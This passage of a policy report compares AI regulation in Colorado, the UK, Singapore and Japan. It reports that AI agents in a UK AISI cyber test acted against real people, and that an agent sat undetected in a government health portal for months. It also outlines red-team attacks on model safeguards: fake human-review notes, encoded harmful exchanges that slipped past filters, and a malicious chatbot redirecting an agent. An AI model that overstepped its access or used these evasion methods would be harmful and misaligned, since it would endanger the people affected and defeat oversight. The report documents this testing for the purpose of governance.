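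Colorado's repair was never tested, because the state replaced the law before it took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed the original law with reservations and asked legislators to improve it before its planned start in February 2026. Businesses complained about the cost of the required assessments, and in August 2025 the legislature postponed the start to the end of June 2026. That December, Trump criticised the law in an executive order against state regulation of AI. In May 2026 Colorado replaced it with a narrower law on automated decisions, due to apply from January 2027. The new law drops the general duty of care and the impact assessments but keeps notices, explanations and human review.

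Colorado kept the law's individual rights but dropped the parts closest to EU-style risk management. The law never applied to any company in its original form, so its end is better evidence about the politics of compliance costs than about whether the duties would have worked.

### Copied laws outside AI

Legislators were copying laws, sometimes including the mistakes, long before they regulated AI. *The Diffusion of Innovations among the American States* (1969), by the political scientist Jack Walker, describes a "fair trade" law that California passed in 1931 to let manufacturers fix retail prices. Twenty states followed its text closely, and ten of them reproduced two serious typographical errors, apparently without noticing them. A comparable mistake in an AI law would be a training-compute threshold written in operations per second instead of total operations.

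Larger studies rely on software. In 2019, *USA Today*, *The Arizona Republic* and the Center for Public Integrity compared nearly a million bills from state legislatures with model bills written by companies and interest groups. They found that legislators had copied at least 10,000 bills almost entirely from these models over eight years, and that more than 2,100 of those became law. *Copy and Paste Lawmaking* (Jansa, Hansen and Gray, 2019) compared the wording of state laws on the same subjects and found more borrowed text where legislatures had fewer resources, such as staff and time in session.

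Bradford, like Shipan and Volden, describes drafters as overworked, and both results fit that description. But a copied bill may be excellent, and a legislature with two researchers may get a better law by copying a good one than by writing its own.

Economists have tried to measure whether borrowed law works. Berkowitz, Pistor and Richard (2003) studied 49 countries in *Economic Development, Legality, and the Transplant Effect*. They combined five ratings, including court efficiency, corruption and expropriation risk, into one index of how well a country's legal institutions function. They then compared how well a country's score was explained by the legal family its law came from, such as English or French, and by how the country had received that law.

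How a country received its law mattered more than where the law came from. Legal institutions worked better in countries that had developed their own law, had adapted a foreign one to local conditions, or had a population already familiar with its principles. They worked worse where foreign law had arrived without adaptation or familiarity, often through colonisation. The economists call this the transplant effect. They argue that people must understand a law and want to use it before lawyers, judges and officials will put effort into making it work.

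The study is a limited guide to AI policy. It concerns whole legal systems rather than single statutes, and most of those systems spread to other countries in the nineteenth century or earlier. With 49 countries, the researchers could not fully separate the effects of the reception of law from the other effects of colonisation. They also used some discretion in judging which countries had adapted the law.

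Still, the proposed mechanism is plausible for AI. Korea's rule on domestic representatives came from three older Korean laws that officials and companies already knew, and it is the part of the AI Basic Act that a frontier developer has responded to. Peru adopted the EU's risk categories with much less preparation and few means of enforcing them. If the transplant effect holds for single statutes, Peru's categories will probably influence banks and clinics less than the same categories do in the EU.

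### Do EU-style rules suit poorer countries?

Some critics go further and argue that European rules harm poorer countries. ITIF's *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South* puts this most bluntly, calling the spread of EU digital law "regulatory imperialism". Most of its evidence concerns privacy law, and that evidence is worth checking because ITIF's funders include large technology companies, which would save money if fewer countries adopted such laws.

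ITIF's best point is that countries can take on the costs of European-style regulation without getting the easier trade that was supposed to come with it. Under the GDPR, personal data can flow freely from the EU to another country if the Commission has found that country's protection adequate. ITIF counted 16 such decisions, of which only two, for Argentina and Uruguay, covered countries in the Global South. India, Kenya and South Africa had passed laws similar to the GDPR without receiving one.

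ITIF's evidence of economic damage is weaker. It cites a study that attributes a 9.1% fall in South Africa's gross output between 2013 and 2018, and a 7.8% fall in Indonesia's, to restrictions on data flows. But the GDPR began to apply only in 2018, so these figures cannot measure the effect of copying it. The study also covers China and Russia, whose data rules have other origins. ITIF describes the growth of Kenya's technology sector before the country's 2019 data protection law, but gives no comparable figures for later years. By contrast, another study it cites found that digital trade rose by up to 14% in countries that obtained an adequacy decision.

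Unlike the GDPR, the AI Act has no adequacy decisions, so a country gains no access to the EU market by copying it. This removes most of the pressure that ITIF calls imperialism. It also removes the main commercial benefit of copying, which makes the cost of compliance harder to justify.

Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, reach a similar conclusion about fit from a very different starting point. They want poorer countries to have more power over AI companies, and object that wealthy governments and corporations wrote the leading rules without those countries. They cite researchers who warn that European rules may not match other countries' social norms, economies and capacity for enforcement. The conclusion is more credible because two sources with such different interests agree on it, although neither measures how an AI law performed.

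Okolo and Raji's main example of an alternative is the AI strategy that the 55-member African Union adopted in 2024. It sorts the risks of AI into four groups: environmental risks, such as electronic waste and data centres that threaten water supplies; risks from the systems themselves, such as bias; structural risks, such as unemployment; and risks to African values, including the loss of indigenous knowledge. Environmental risks and risks to African values have no category of their own on the EU's high-risk list. The strategy is not binding, so it gives governments no power over developers.

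National bills written in Africa have also had problems. A Nigerian bill that passed its second reading in December 2024 sets out ethical principles and requires risk assessments, but Okolo and Raji find that it lacks detailed legal and technical requirements. Critics of a Kenyan bill to license work on AI and robotics say it is too narrow and has no effective means of enforcement.

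## The United Kingdom: testing models without a law

Britain has set up a body to test frontier models but has so far passed no law on them, whereas South Korea passed a law and then had to work out how to apply it. The British government founded the testing body as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. Its staff measure whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, and they try to defeat the developers' safeguards. Developers take part voluntarily, so they don't make changes after testing to avoid a British fine.

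### Staff, money and access

In 2025 the institute put its budget at £66 million a year and had more than 100 technical staff. Stan (2026) reports in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that Bloomberg calls it the world's best-funded government-backed AI body. The EU has legal powers that Britain lacks, but only 36 people in the unit that evaluates models.

Leading developers agreed at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023 that governments could test their models before release. But six months later, a House of Commons committee found that the institute had been unable to get some developers' models, according to Rowe's *MPs on AI*. The committee wanted the next government to name any developer that had refused. In January 2026, a minister told the House of Lords that the institute had tested more than 30 frontier models, according to Parallel Parliament's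 *AI Systems* (2026). That figure does not show how many of the tests took place before release, or how much the testers could see.

The terms are informal. In 2025 the government signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI, neither legally binding. That September, both companies described what they had given the testers. Anthropic provided versions of its models with and without safeguards, documents about known weaknesses, and the scores its filters gave to messages. OpenAI provided unreleased prototypes of its safeguards and versions of its models with some of the usual refusals removed.

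This kind of access makes a test much more informative. A tester who can see the filter's score learns how close an attack came to succeeding and can adjust the next attempt, while someone attacking the public product learns only that it refused a request. A statute could require a developer to hand over a model, but it would be harder to write one that made engineers share unfinished work and explain its faults.

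### What developers changed after the tests

Anthropic's account gives the most specific example of a change made after testing. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, attacked the filters that screen conversations for dangerous content. One attack added false notes that a human had already reviewed the material, and Anthropic fixed that weakness. Another encoded harmful exchanges so that the filters did not recognise them, and it worked for many different requests. Anthropic said it responded by restructuring its safeguards against the whole class of attack instead of blocking the one example.

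OpenAI said AISI had sent it more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in the safeguards against biological misuse of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. Some of the reports led to engineering fixes, changes in how OpenAI enforced its policies, or further training of its filters.

Both accounts are detailed, and no law anywhere required the repairs. But the companies wrote the accounts themselves, and each had an interest in looking cooperative. Anthropic credited the British and American testers jointly, so the British share is unclear. Both companies also employ their own testers and pay outsiders to find flaws, so someone else might have found the same flaws later. The institute may only have led the companies to fix them sooner, which matters a lot if an attacker would otherwise have found them first. Even so, restructured safeguards are a bigger change than the form Anthropic filed in Korea.

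Broader figures are harder to interpret. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before models were released, citing an annual report from the government department then responsible for it. That count does not show how many the developers fixed. In its own Frontier AI Trends Report of December 2025, the institute compared two models released six months apart. Its experts needed about 10 minutes to find a general way around the earlier model's biological safeguards and more than seven hours for the later one. Safeguards had clearly improved, though the developer's own work could explain that. The institute had also found such a method for every system it tested.

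Anthropic and OpenAI had their own reasons to make these repairs, which protected them from scandal and did not stop them from selling anything. Neither company described delaying a release or retraining a model because of the institute. A harder test would come if the institute judged a model too dangerous and the developer wanted to sell it anyway. The institute could warn ministers or the public, but it could not stop the sale.

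According to Westminster Brief, the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds told Parliament that AISI's pre-release analysis had not prevented Grok, xAI's chatbot, from producing more than 3 million sexualised images, and asked whether the voluntary approach needed a review. The minister replied that many of the images were already illegal. The case shows that a developer can release a harmful product in a country with a well-regarded testing body. It is little evidence of the quality of AISI's work, which concentrates on threats such as weapons and cyberattacks.

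In August 2026 the institute reported that AI agents with internet access had acted against real people during one of its cyber tests. It paused its riskiest cyber tests while it restricted internet access, introduced live monitoring and reconsidered the tests' design. The AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced on 1 October that most testing could resume. If Parliament made testing compulsory, developers could reasonably ask the institute to prove that it could contain the models they had to hand over.

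### The plan for compulsory testing

The Labour Party's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models, according to City AM's *Kendall faces tough test to rescue UK’s broken AI policy*. That November, Peter Kyle, technology secretary in Keir Starmer's new government, said he would turn the voluntary testing agreements into law within a year and make the institute independent of ministers.

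The bill never appeared. In 2025 British newspapers reported that ministers had delayed it, partly to align with the Trump administration and later to write a broader bill that would also cover copyright. In December, Kyle's successor, Liz Kendall, told lawmakers she did not expect an overarching AI bill in the next session of Parliament (Hersey, 2025, *UK govt more focused on specific legislation than an AI bill*).

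Andy Burnham, who became prime minister in 2026, has kept the option of a law open without committing to one. On 3 August his AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Reuters' Paul Sandle that Britain would consider regulation if voluntary testing no longer protected the public. In September a government spokesperson warned that the current framework might not be enough as AI became more capable, according to Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026). That framework consists of general laws on areas such as data protection, product safety and employment. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), from Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, had just examined the framework's problems, including those with testing systems before they reach the market.

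In a letter of 23 September, Narayan (2026) told Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons business committee, that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". At Labour's conference soon afterwards, Narayan said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He argued that Britain had already effectively banned superintelligence, because the country lacked the energy and data centres to build it and copyright law made developing a frontier language model there illegal.

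*UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) quotes the lawyer John Buyers, who thinks this overstates the law. A developer that trains on unlicensed material in Britain risks a lawsuit from the copyright owners but is unlikely to be committing a crime. The law also does little about models trained elsewhere. Getty Images sued the developer Stability AI in London for copying its pictures to train an image generator, then dropped that claim because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain. OpenAI and Anthropic can train in the United States and still sell to British customers.

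### Washington interrupts the tests

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. According to Stan, the official reason was to make sure that US systems were secure before partners received the models. A senior official added that the policy applied "because they're American companies".

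Anthropic had already kept its Mythos 5.1 model from AISI, saying it was available only to certain American organisations. On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reports that AISI would not get to test these models either, making this the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model.

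The White House then reversed its request, according to a Telegraph report of 11 October cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The next day, Narayan announced that the institute had resumed testing frontier models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri say the institute regained access after 17 days, which matches the time between the two newspaper reports. The gap in access was probably longer for Anthropic's models, since the company had held back Mythos 5.1 before the first report. The institute had also paused its own riskiest cyber tests for part of that time, so it would have missed some results even with full access.

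The companies appear to have stopped sharing because of a request, not a legal order. A developer that depends on the American government for permission to export, and often for contracts, has good reason to agree. The technology deal that Britain and the United States signed in 2025 did not prevent the halt.

### The Cyber Bill's AI clause

In the same speech on 12 October, Narayan announced amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates the security rules for essential services such as energy and water. *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the amendments would cover the reporting of serious AI incidents and near misses, reviews of serious incidents, and risks from AI to essential services. The government tabled the amendment on 19 October and promised to consult industry on the regulations that would follow, according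 to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*.

Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, describes a much broader clause. Smith says it would let ministers inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, require them to run tests and penalise those that refused. A developer could fall under the Bill as a critical supplier if, for example, an energy company or data centre used its model. Smith also objects that the government introduced the clause at the last stage for substantial amendments, which left about one day for serious debate.

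Smith criticises the clause, but the two descriptions are compatible. The clause gives ministers a power and leaves most of the details to regulations. Ministers may intend to use that power only for incident reports, but the wording would let a later government go further. Developers cannot know what they will have to do until the regulations exist.

The penalties could be large enough to matter to frontier developers. As introduced in November 2025, the Bill allowed fines of up to £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever was higher, for the most serious breaches. If ministers applied the same limit to frontier developers, a company with annual revenue of $47 billion, the figure Anthropic gave in June, could face a fine of up to about $1.9 billion.

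Even a regulator with legal authority over developers worldwide would find some easier to influence than others. Anthropic sells to British companies and could lose those sales. A Chinese developer that publishes its weights may earn nothing from a British water company that downloads them, so it has little to lose by ignoring an order. The regulator would have to make its demands of the water company, which can stop using the model but cannot explain how the developer trained it.

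Incident reporting also depends on someone noticing the incident. Carla Baker of the security company Palo Alto Networks told Muncaster that OpenAI's agent had been in an Australian government health portal for months before anyone detected and disclosed it. A rule requiring a report within 72 hours of discovery would not have produced an earlier report in that case. Baker wants any reporting duty to come with monitoring of agents as they run.

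### The committee's ten gaps

Byrne's committee opened an inquiry on 13 October. It first questioned former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, then representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, and finally the institute and government officials, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026).

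The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published its report, *Guardrails for growth*, on 18 November 2026. The MPs praise AISI's work but find that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that companies will provide access to new models before release, disclose incidents, or act when they disagree with the government about a model's safety. Seven of the committee's eleven members belong to the governing party, so ministers cannot easily dismiss the findings as criticism from the opposition.

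The committee lists ten gaps in Britain's framework. Parliament could close some of them alone, but others concern decisions that companies make abroad.

| Gap identified by the committee | What a British law could achieve alone |
|---|---|
| No definition of unacceptable harms and risks | Parliament can set one without any developer's consent |
| No statutory power over model access | It can make access a condition of sale in Britain |
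| No independent verification of safety claims | It can make verification a condition of sale |
| Weak controls on training, internal use and containment | Little, where the work happens abroad |
| No proof of safety before release | It can make proof a condition of sale |
| No mandatory incident reporting | It can bind companies that do business in Britain |
| No power to restrict or halt a model's use | It can stop sales in Britain only |
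| Weak safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse | Little, since Britons can download weights published abroad |
| Inadequate liability and compensation | Courts can act most easily against companies with British assets |
| Weak protection for whistleblowers | It can protect staff who work in Britain |

The committee acknowledges that companies based in the United States and China develop most of the leading models, beyond Britain's "jurisdictional reach". Google DeepMind is a partial exception, since its owner is American but its headquarters are in London. British rules on whistleblowers or internal safety procedures would affect many of the people who build Gemini. Google could move some of that work abroad, but not as easily as it could withdraw a product.

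The report proposes that the government combine five approaches: targeted laws against known risks, a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, a set of digital rights with remedies, criminal penalties for misusing models, and an international convention. The duty to prevent harm would be the most flexible, because Parliament would not need to amend it every time the technology changes. British workplace safety law similarly requires employers to do what is reasonably practicable to keep people safe and to work out the measures themselves.

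Someone still has to judge whether a developer has done enough. AISI has the expertise, but the committee stresses that it is not a regulator. There is a case for keeping it that way, because engineers may be less willing to show a half-finished safeguard to people who could fine them for its faults. A separate regulator could avoid this problem if AISI did not have to pass on everything it learned, but the regulator would then know less.

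### Would a law cost Britain access to models?

On 6 December, the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected the idea of a testing law. *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* (Corbett, 2026) quotes him as saying it was "not as easy" as passing a law to make the risks go away. He told the BBC that the difficulty would come if Britain took a legal step and "lost access to the frontier models" as a result. The Financial Times reported his view that a legal duty to test models before release would be counterproductive and that no country could pass such a law on its own. *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models* (Constantin, 2026) combines these reports with one from the Guardian, which said officials feared that AISI could lose its early access to American tools if there were a new regulator.

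Reynolds worries that British users would lose access to models already on sale elsewhere, while the officials worry that the institute would lose access to models before release. A developer would lose almost nothing by ending voluntary testing, but it would lose revenue if it stopped selling to British customers.

Neither warning names a developer that has threatened to do either. Reynolds described a possible consequence, and the Guardian reported what officials feared. Companies have made such threats elsewhere. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in May 2023 that the company might leave the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act, but said two days later that it had no plans to do so. Meta withheld some of its Llama models from Europe in 2024. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google continued to sell in the EU after the Commission gained the power to demand access to their models.

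Regulation appears to delay or prevent a modest share of model releases. Smith argues that it slows access, citing research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the EU, compared with the United States. But Britain reached 7% without any law on frontier models, so that figure must have other causes, perhaps including privacy law. If a British testing law raised the rate to the EU's level, it would affect four more releases in every hundred.

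That comparison may be too favourable to a law, because Britain has about 69 million people, less than a sixth of the EU's population. A developer that accepts a costly duty to keep its European customers might not accept it for Britain alone. If a law only required the large developers to continue the testing they already allow, complying would cost them little, while leaving would cost them all their British revenue. They would have more reason to consider leaving if the law let Britain block a release for months or if they expected many other governments to demand separate tests.

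The blogger oliritchie, in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, proposes something close to this modest version. Most frontier developers have already accepted voluntary safety principles agreed in Seoul in 2024, and a law could build on these by requiring testing before release. Such a law would change little while developers kept their promises. Its purpose would be to stop a developer from opting out when a test became inconvenient.

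The strongest evidence for Reynolds's concern is the White House's request that Anthropic and OpenAI withhold their new models from AISI. If a British law in force that September had banned the sale of any frontier model AISI had not tested, the companies could have complied with both governments only by keeping those models off the British market until the White House withdrew its request. Under the voluntary system, a missed test did not prevent a release.

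Parliament could write an exception for models that a foreign government had prevented the developer from sharing. This would protect British customers, but it would also let the US government suspend the British testing duty whenever it chose. Requiring testing soon after release, rather than before, would reduce the conflict but would expose the public to an untested model for a few weeks.

Losing access to frontier models would harm Britain's cyber security. Muncaster reports that British officials have used them to find more than 400 flaws in public computer systems, which they then fixed. If attackers had the latest models and the government did not, defenders would fall behind. Yet Britain has faced restrictions on access even without legislating. Stan notes that earlier in 2026 the US government blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national, and Mythos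 5.1 went only to American organisations at first.

Byrne replied to Reynolds that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain, Constantin reports. He is right about the law. Britain already decides which cars, medicines and toys companies may sell there, wherever they make them, and the EU and South Korea have passed AI laws that apply to foreign developers. A single country can therefore pass such a law, contrary to the claim that none could. But a developer might not accept the terms, and they would not cover the training and internal use of models abroad, which Byrne's own committee lists among the gaps.

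Britain can also set terms as a customer. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want AISI to help define the testing that the government requires when it buys AI for critical infrastructure, with an existing accreditation body certifying British companies to carry it out. A developer that refused the tests would lose the contract but could still sell to everyone else. This gives Britain less leverage than a law would, but it gives developers no reason to leave. Cavanaugh and Camilleri recommend it partly because they think the institute can no longer count on early access to models. The new role would go beyond the institute's current work in security research, so it would need a political decision.

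### The Manchester Compact

Burnham is focusing mainly on an international agreement. On 30 November he told MPs about a letter he had just received from AISI, which warned that companies were using AI to build their next models and that this appeared to be speeding up development. Byrne (2026), in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, gives a transcript of the exchange and says the prime minister took up many of the principles in the committee's report. AISI has no legal power, but warnings like this can change what the British government does, even when they do not change what a developer does.

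Britain will hold the G20 presidency in 2027 and wants the group to agree a "Manchester Compact". According to the Prime Minister's Office, it would cover human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and the use of AI for public benefit. Burnham has indicated that these principles should come before a British AI bill. The committee wants a firmer agreement in the form of a global convention on AI safety, and has asked for evidence on how Britain could secure one during its presidency.

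The G20 has the right members for this. It includes the United States and China, whose governments can give orders to nearly all frontier developers, as well as the EU, South Korea, Brazil and Canada. The country that holds the presidency sets the agenda and prepares the first drafts, but the group works by consensus and its declarations are not legally binding. In 2019 it endorsed AI principles, drawn from the OECD's, that called for AI to be safe and accountable but gave no government a right to see a model.

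General principles alone would add little. Two days before Reynolds's interview, King Charles hosted a summit that produced another set, the Dumfries House Principles. Blaise Metreweli, the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service, had also just called for testing before release to become normal practice. Many governments and companies can agree with that call because it does not specify who does the testing or what happens if a model fails.

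A compact could help Britain more by settling a specific problem. For example, G20 members could promise to let their companies give new models to trusted foreign testers, or to limit any national review to a fixed number of days. That would directly address what happened in September. The American government would have to give up some control over its companies' most sensitive products, so it would probably accept such a promise only for close allies, if at all.

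Incident reporting looks like the easiest part to agree on. The EU already requires it, Britain is preparing its own rules, and Trump's AI task force said on 9 October that developers must report security incidents involving their models. If the G20 agreed on what counts as a serious incident and how soon developers must report it, they could send the same report to several governments. AISI could contribute a lot to the definition because it has run such tests and has had to report its own incident.

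Such an agreement would also make a later British law easier to enforce. If the main governments had already accepted independent checks, a British testing duty would set no precedent, and a company would have much less reason to fight it. Burnham's plan to put the agreement before the law makes sense if the G20 agrees on precise terms in 2027. If it produces only general principles, Britain will have waited another year and AISI will still need the consent of the developers and the US government.

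## Singapore and Japan: voluntary frameworks and shared tests

An agreement like the Manchester Compact needs wording and test methods, and negotiators usually start from what already exists. Singapore and Japan have spent several years producing such material. Neither country is home to a leading frontier developer or fines AI companies that ignore the material. If this approach works, parts of the material should appear in other governments' rules or in developers' own practice.

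### Singapore's framework for AI agents

Josephine Teo, Singapore's minister for digital development, launched a governance framework for AI agents at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Her ministry's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) describes it as the first in the world to include a comprehensive guide for businesses that deploy agents. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which regulates telecoms and media and promotes the digital economy, wrote the framework and revised it in May after more than 60 companies commented.

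IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) is for organisations that use agents, whether they build or buy them. Before deployment, a company should work out how much damage an agent could do and limit it. An agent that can only read a database is safer than one that can change it, and a wrongly scheduled meeting is easier to undo than an email to a customer. For higher-risk actions, IMDA prefers limits built into the system to instructions that an agent might not follow, so a company should block a forbidden tool rather than only tell the agent not to use it.

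People remain accountable for what agents do. They should approve irreversible or high-stakes actions, such as payments, and the company should check that they consider each action before approving it. Reviewers who almost never reject a proposal, or who approve each one within seconds, may be rubber-stamping. The company should also test the agent's whole sequence of steps, release the agent gradually and keep logs.

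Users also have responsibilities, so a company should tell them what the agent can do, what data it uses and whom to contact if something goes wrong. Employees who work with agents need training, and enough practice at the underlying job to do it themselves if the agent fails.

In one of IMDA's case studies, for example, the Singaporean software company Dayos sorts its internal IT requests by how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically check each step. Its agent handles 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer. For another 30%, it proposes a fix that an engineer must approve. It does not work on the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

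Almost all of this work falls on the companies that use a model, so the framework affects frontier developers mainly through their customers. IMDA advises these companies to settle security and data protection in their contracts, ask for logs and disclosures, and consider another supplier or a narrower use if they cannot get them. A large bank might win such terms from OpenAI, but a small firm would probably have to accept the standard contract. Compliance is voluntary, though Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes that organisations are still legally accountable for their agents' actions.

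Google took a more direct part, working with three Singaporean agencies to test agents that operate a computer through the screen, as a person would. An agent helping with social assistance applications often included personal details that the applications did not need. In another test, an agent sometimes opened arbitrary web addresses on a malicious chatbot's instructions. IMDA suggests using lists of permitted websites or better instructions. Customers can apply either without any change to Google's model.

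IMDA thanks Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Tencent for their contributions. It does not list OpenAI or Anthropic, but it adapted its diagram of an agent's components partly from a guide by Anthropic.

There is less evidence of borrowing from Singapore. LatticeFlow AI's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* turns Singapore's text into 18 risks and 94 controls for the company's customers. This is reuse, but by a vendor, and the vendor had not yet linked the controls to pass-or-fail tests.

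Korea's June 2026 bill on agents looks more likely to reflect IMDA's influence, since IMDA had recommended the same advance limits on an agent's actions five months earlier. But security engineers have long given software only the permissions it needs, so the Korean drafters could easily have reached the same idea without reading IMDA's text.

### What Southeast Asia copied

The best-documented reuse is of Singapore's 2020 general AI governance framework, which covers four areas: a company's internal governance, how far people take part in decisions, the management of data and models, and communication with those affected. In February 2024 the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), which then had ten members, published a guide to AI governance with the same four areas. Singapore chaired the meeting of digital ministers that endorsed it. A 2025 follow-up on generative AI reused the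 nine headings of another Singaporean framework.

The shared structure is too specific to be a coincidence, and the adopters were in direct contact. But the ASEAN guide is voluntary as well, so it gave governments no new power over developers. Vietnam, an ASEAN member, passed a binding AI law in December 2025 that sorts systems by risk and applies its main duties to high-risk ones, which is closer to the EU's approach than to Singapore's.

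### AI Verify and its American mapping

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) launched AI Verify, a testing toolkit, in 2022 and released it as open-source software a year later. A company uses it to check an AI system against 11 principles, such as fairness, robustness and human oversight. Some checks are technical, such as measuring whether a lending model makes more mistakes about women than about men. Others are questions about how the company works, which it answers with supporting documents. The report does not certify that the system is safe.

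In October 2023, IMDA and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a table that matches AI Verify's checks with NIST's voluntary framework for managing AI risks. NIST (2023) lists the American requirement for policies on managing AI risk beside Singaporean checks under nine headings, from transparency to data governance. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Explaining the Crosswalk Between Singapore’s AI Verify Testing Framework* says the table is meant to let a company that has adopted one framework use that work to meet the criteria of the other. NIST (2025) extended the mapping to its separate profile for generative AI.

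NIST has similar tables for international standards and other frameworks, so the mapping does not mean that the United States adopted AI Verify. NIST's *Crosswalk Documents* invites outsiders to submit more tables, which NIST staff review before posting. NIST did not have to change its own text for any of this.

The mapping could still matter in court. Texas's AI law, in force since January 2026, can protect a company that finds its own violation through an internal review if it substantially follows NIST's generative AI profile or another recognised framework. A company with AI Verify results could use the mapping to show which parts of the profile it had covered. Singapore's checks would then have a legal use, although Texas legislators chose the American document.

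Google and Microsoft have joined the foundation that maintains AI Verify. Membership shows support, but neither company is known to have changed a frontier model because of a result from the toolkit.

### Testing in ten languages

Singapore has also helped lead three joint tests by an international network of government AI institutes. In 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 in a pilot that the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes as a proof of concept. They found that small differences in method could change the results. Scores from different countries are therefore hard to compare unless the testers have agreed on details such as the wording of the prompts.

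The next exercise tested models in ten languages, including Malay, Kiswahili, Farsi and Telugu, according to GovInsider's *Singapore introduces three new AI governance initiatives*. Developers do much of their safety work in English, so a model that refuses a dangerous request in English may answer it in another language. Singapore, Japan and Britain led the work, according to the network's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). The testers gave two models more than 6,000 translated prompts covering five kinds of harm, including violent crime and breaches of privacy. Both people and a language model judged the answers.

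The strength of the safeguards varied by language and type of harm, and so did the reliability of the automated judge. An unreliable judge can hide weak safeguards. If a model gave harmful answers to 20 of 100 prompts in Telugu and the judge missed half of them, the measured share of safe answers would be 90%, when the true share was 80%. The testers also found that literal translations were not enough, because a threat or an insult may depend on local culture.

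In July 2025 the network published its first results on agents. Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led those on cyberattacks. The main aim was to improve testing methods, not to rank models. Singapore AISI's *Evaluation Report on “Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains”* says the exercise was meant to "seed a common approach" to testing frontier models in many languages.

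The approach could enter law through the EU. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) reports that the office was one of three members that ran the cyber tests. Its staff could use what they learned when evaluating models under the AI Act, though the office has not publicly linked any enforcement test to the exercise.

The United States, by contrast, helped lead the pilot, but the Australian Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) and UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* do not list it among the participants in the language and agent tests. The country with the most influence over frontier developers therefore had no visible part in developing these testing methods.

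Both models in the language exercise had published weights, so the testers did not need the developers' permission. This suits a small state, which can find faults without negotiating access as Britain did, but it gives the developer less reason to respond. Anthropic and OpenAI have described repairs that followed AISI's private tests, while no developer has publicly credited a repair to the network's joint tests.

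### The Singapore Consensus

In April 2025, Singapore brought together researchers from the United States, China and other countries to agree on priorities for AI safety research. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, published the following month, had more than 100 contributors, including people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

"The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities" divides AI safety research into three kinds of work: assessing a system's risks, building systems that behave as intended, and monitoring and controlling them after release. It also identifies problems on which rival companies and countries could cooperate because they would all benefit from a solution. One example is finding better ways to measure dangerous capabilities, which a developer gains little commercially from keeping secret.

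Singapore got American and Chinese researchers to contribute to the Singapore Consensus in 2025, which few governments could have done. It is much less clear whether the Consensus changed anyone's research. Many contributors already worked on the topics it recommends, so a laboratory that now studies them may only be continuing its earlier plans. A new research programme whose funder gave the Consensus as its reason would be better evidence.

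### The Hiroshima code of conduct

Japan has worked mainly through the G7. During its 2023 presidency, it started the Hiroshima AI Process, and that October the G7 leaders published a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. Under the code's 11 actions, developers should test for risks before and after release, publish what their systems can and cannot do, share information about incidents, protect their models from theft, and help users recognise AI-generated content. They should also support safety research and technical standards, and protect personal data and intellectual property.

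Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and four other American companies had made similar promises to the White House in July 2023, three months before the code appeared. For these companies, the code added fairly little beyond its wording on data and standards, but it gave the other G7 members a text of their own to refer to.

A code without reporting is hard to monitor, so the G7 asked the OECD to design a questionnaire. The scheme opened in February 2025. The OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency* names the first 19 organisations to file reports, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. At least seven were Japanese companies, such as Fujitsu, NTT and SoftBank, and one was a school. Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers were not among the 19. Neither was Amazon, although it had pledged to take part, according to CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code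 of conduct implementation*.

### What the reports reveal

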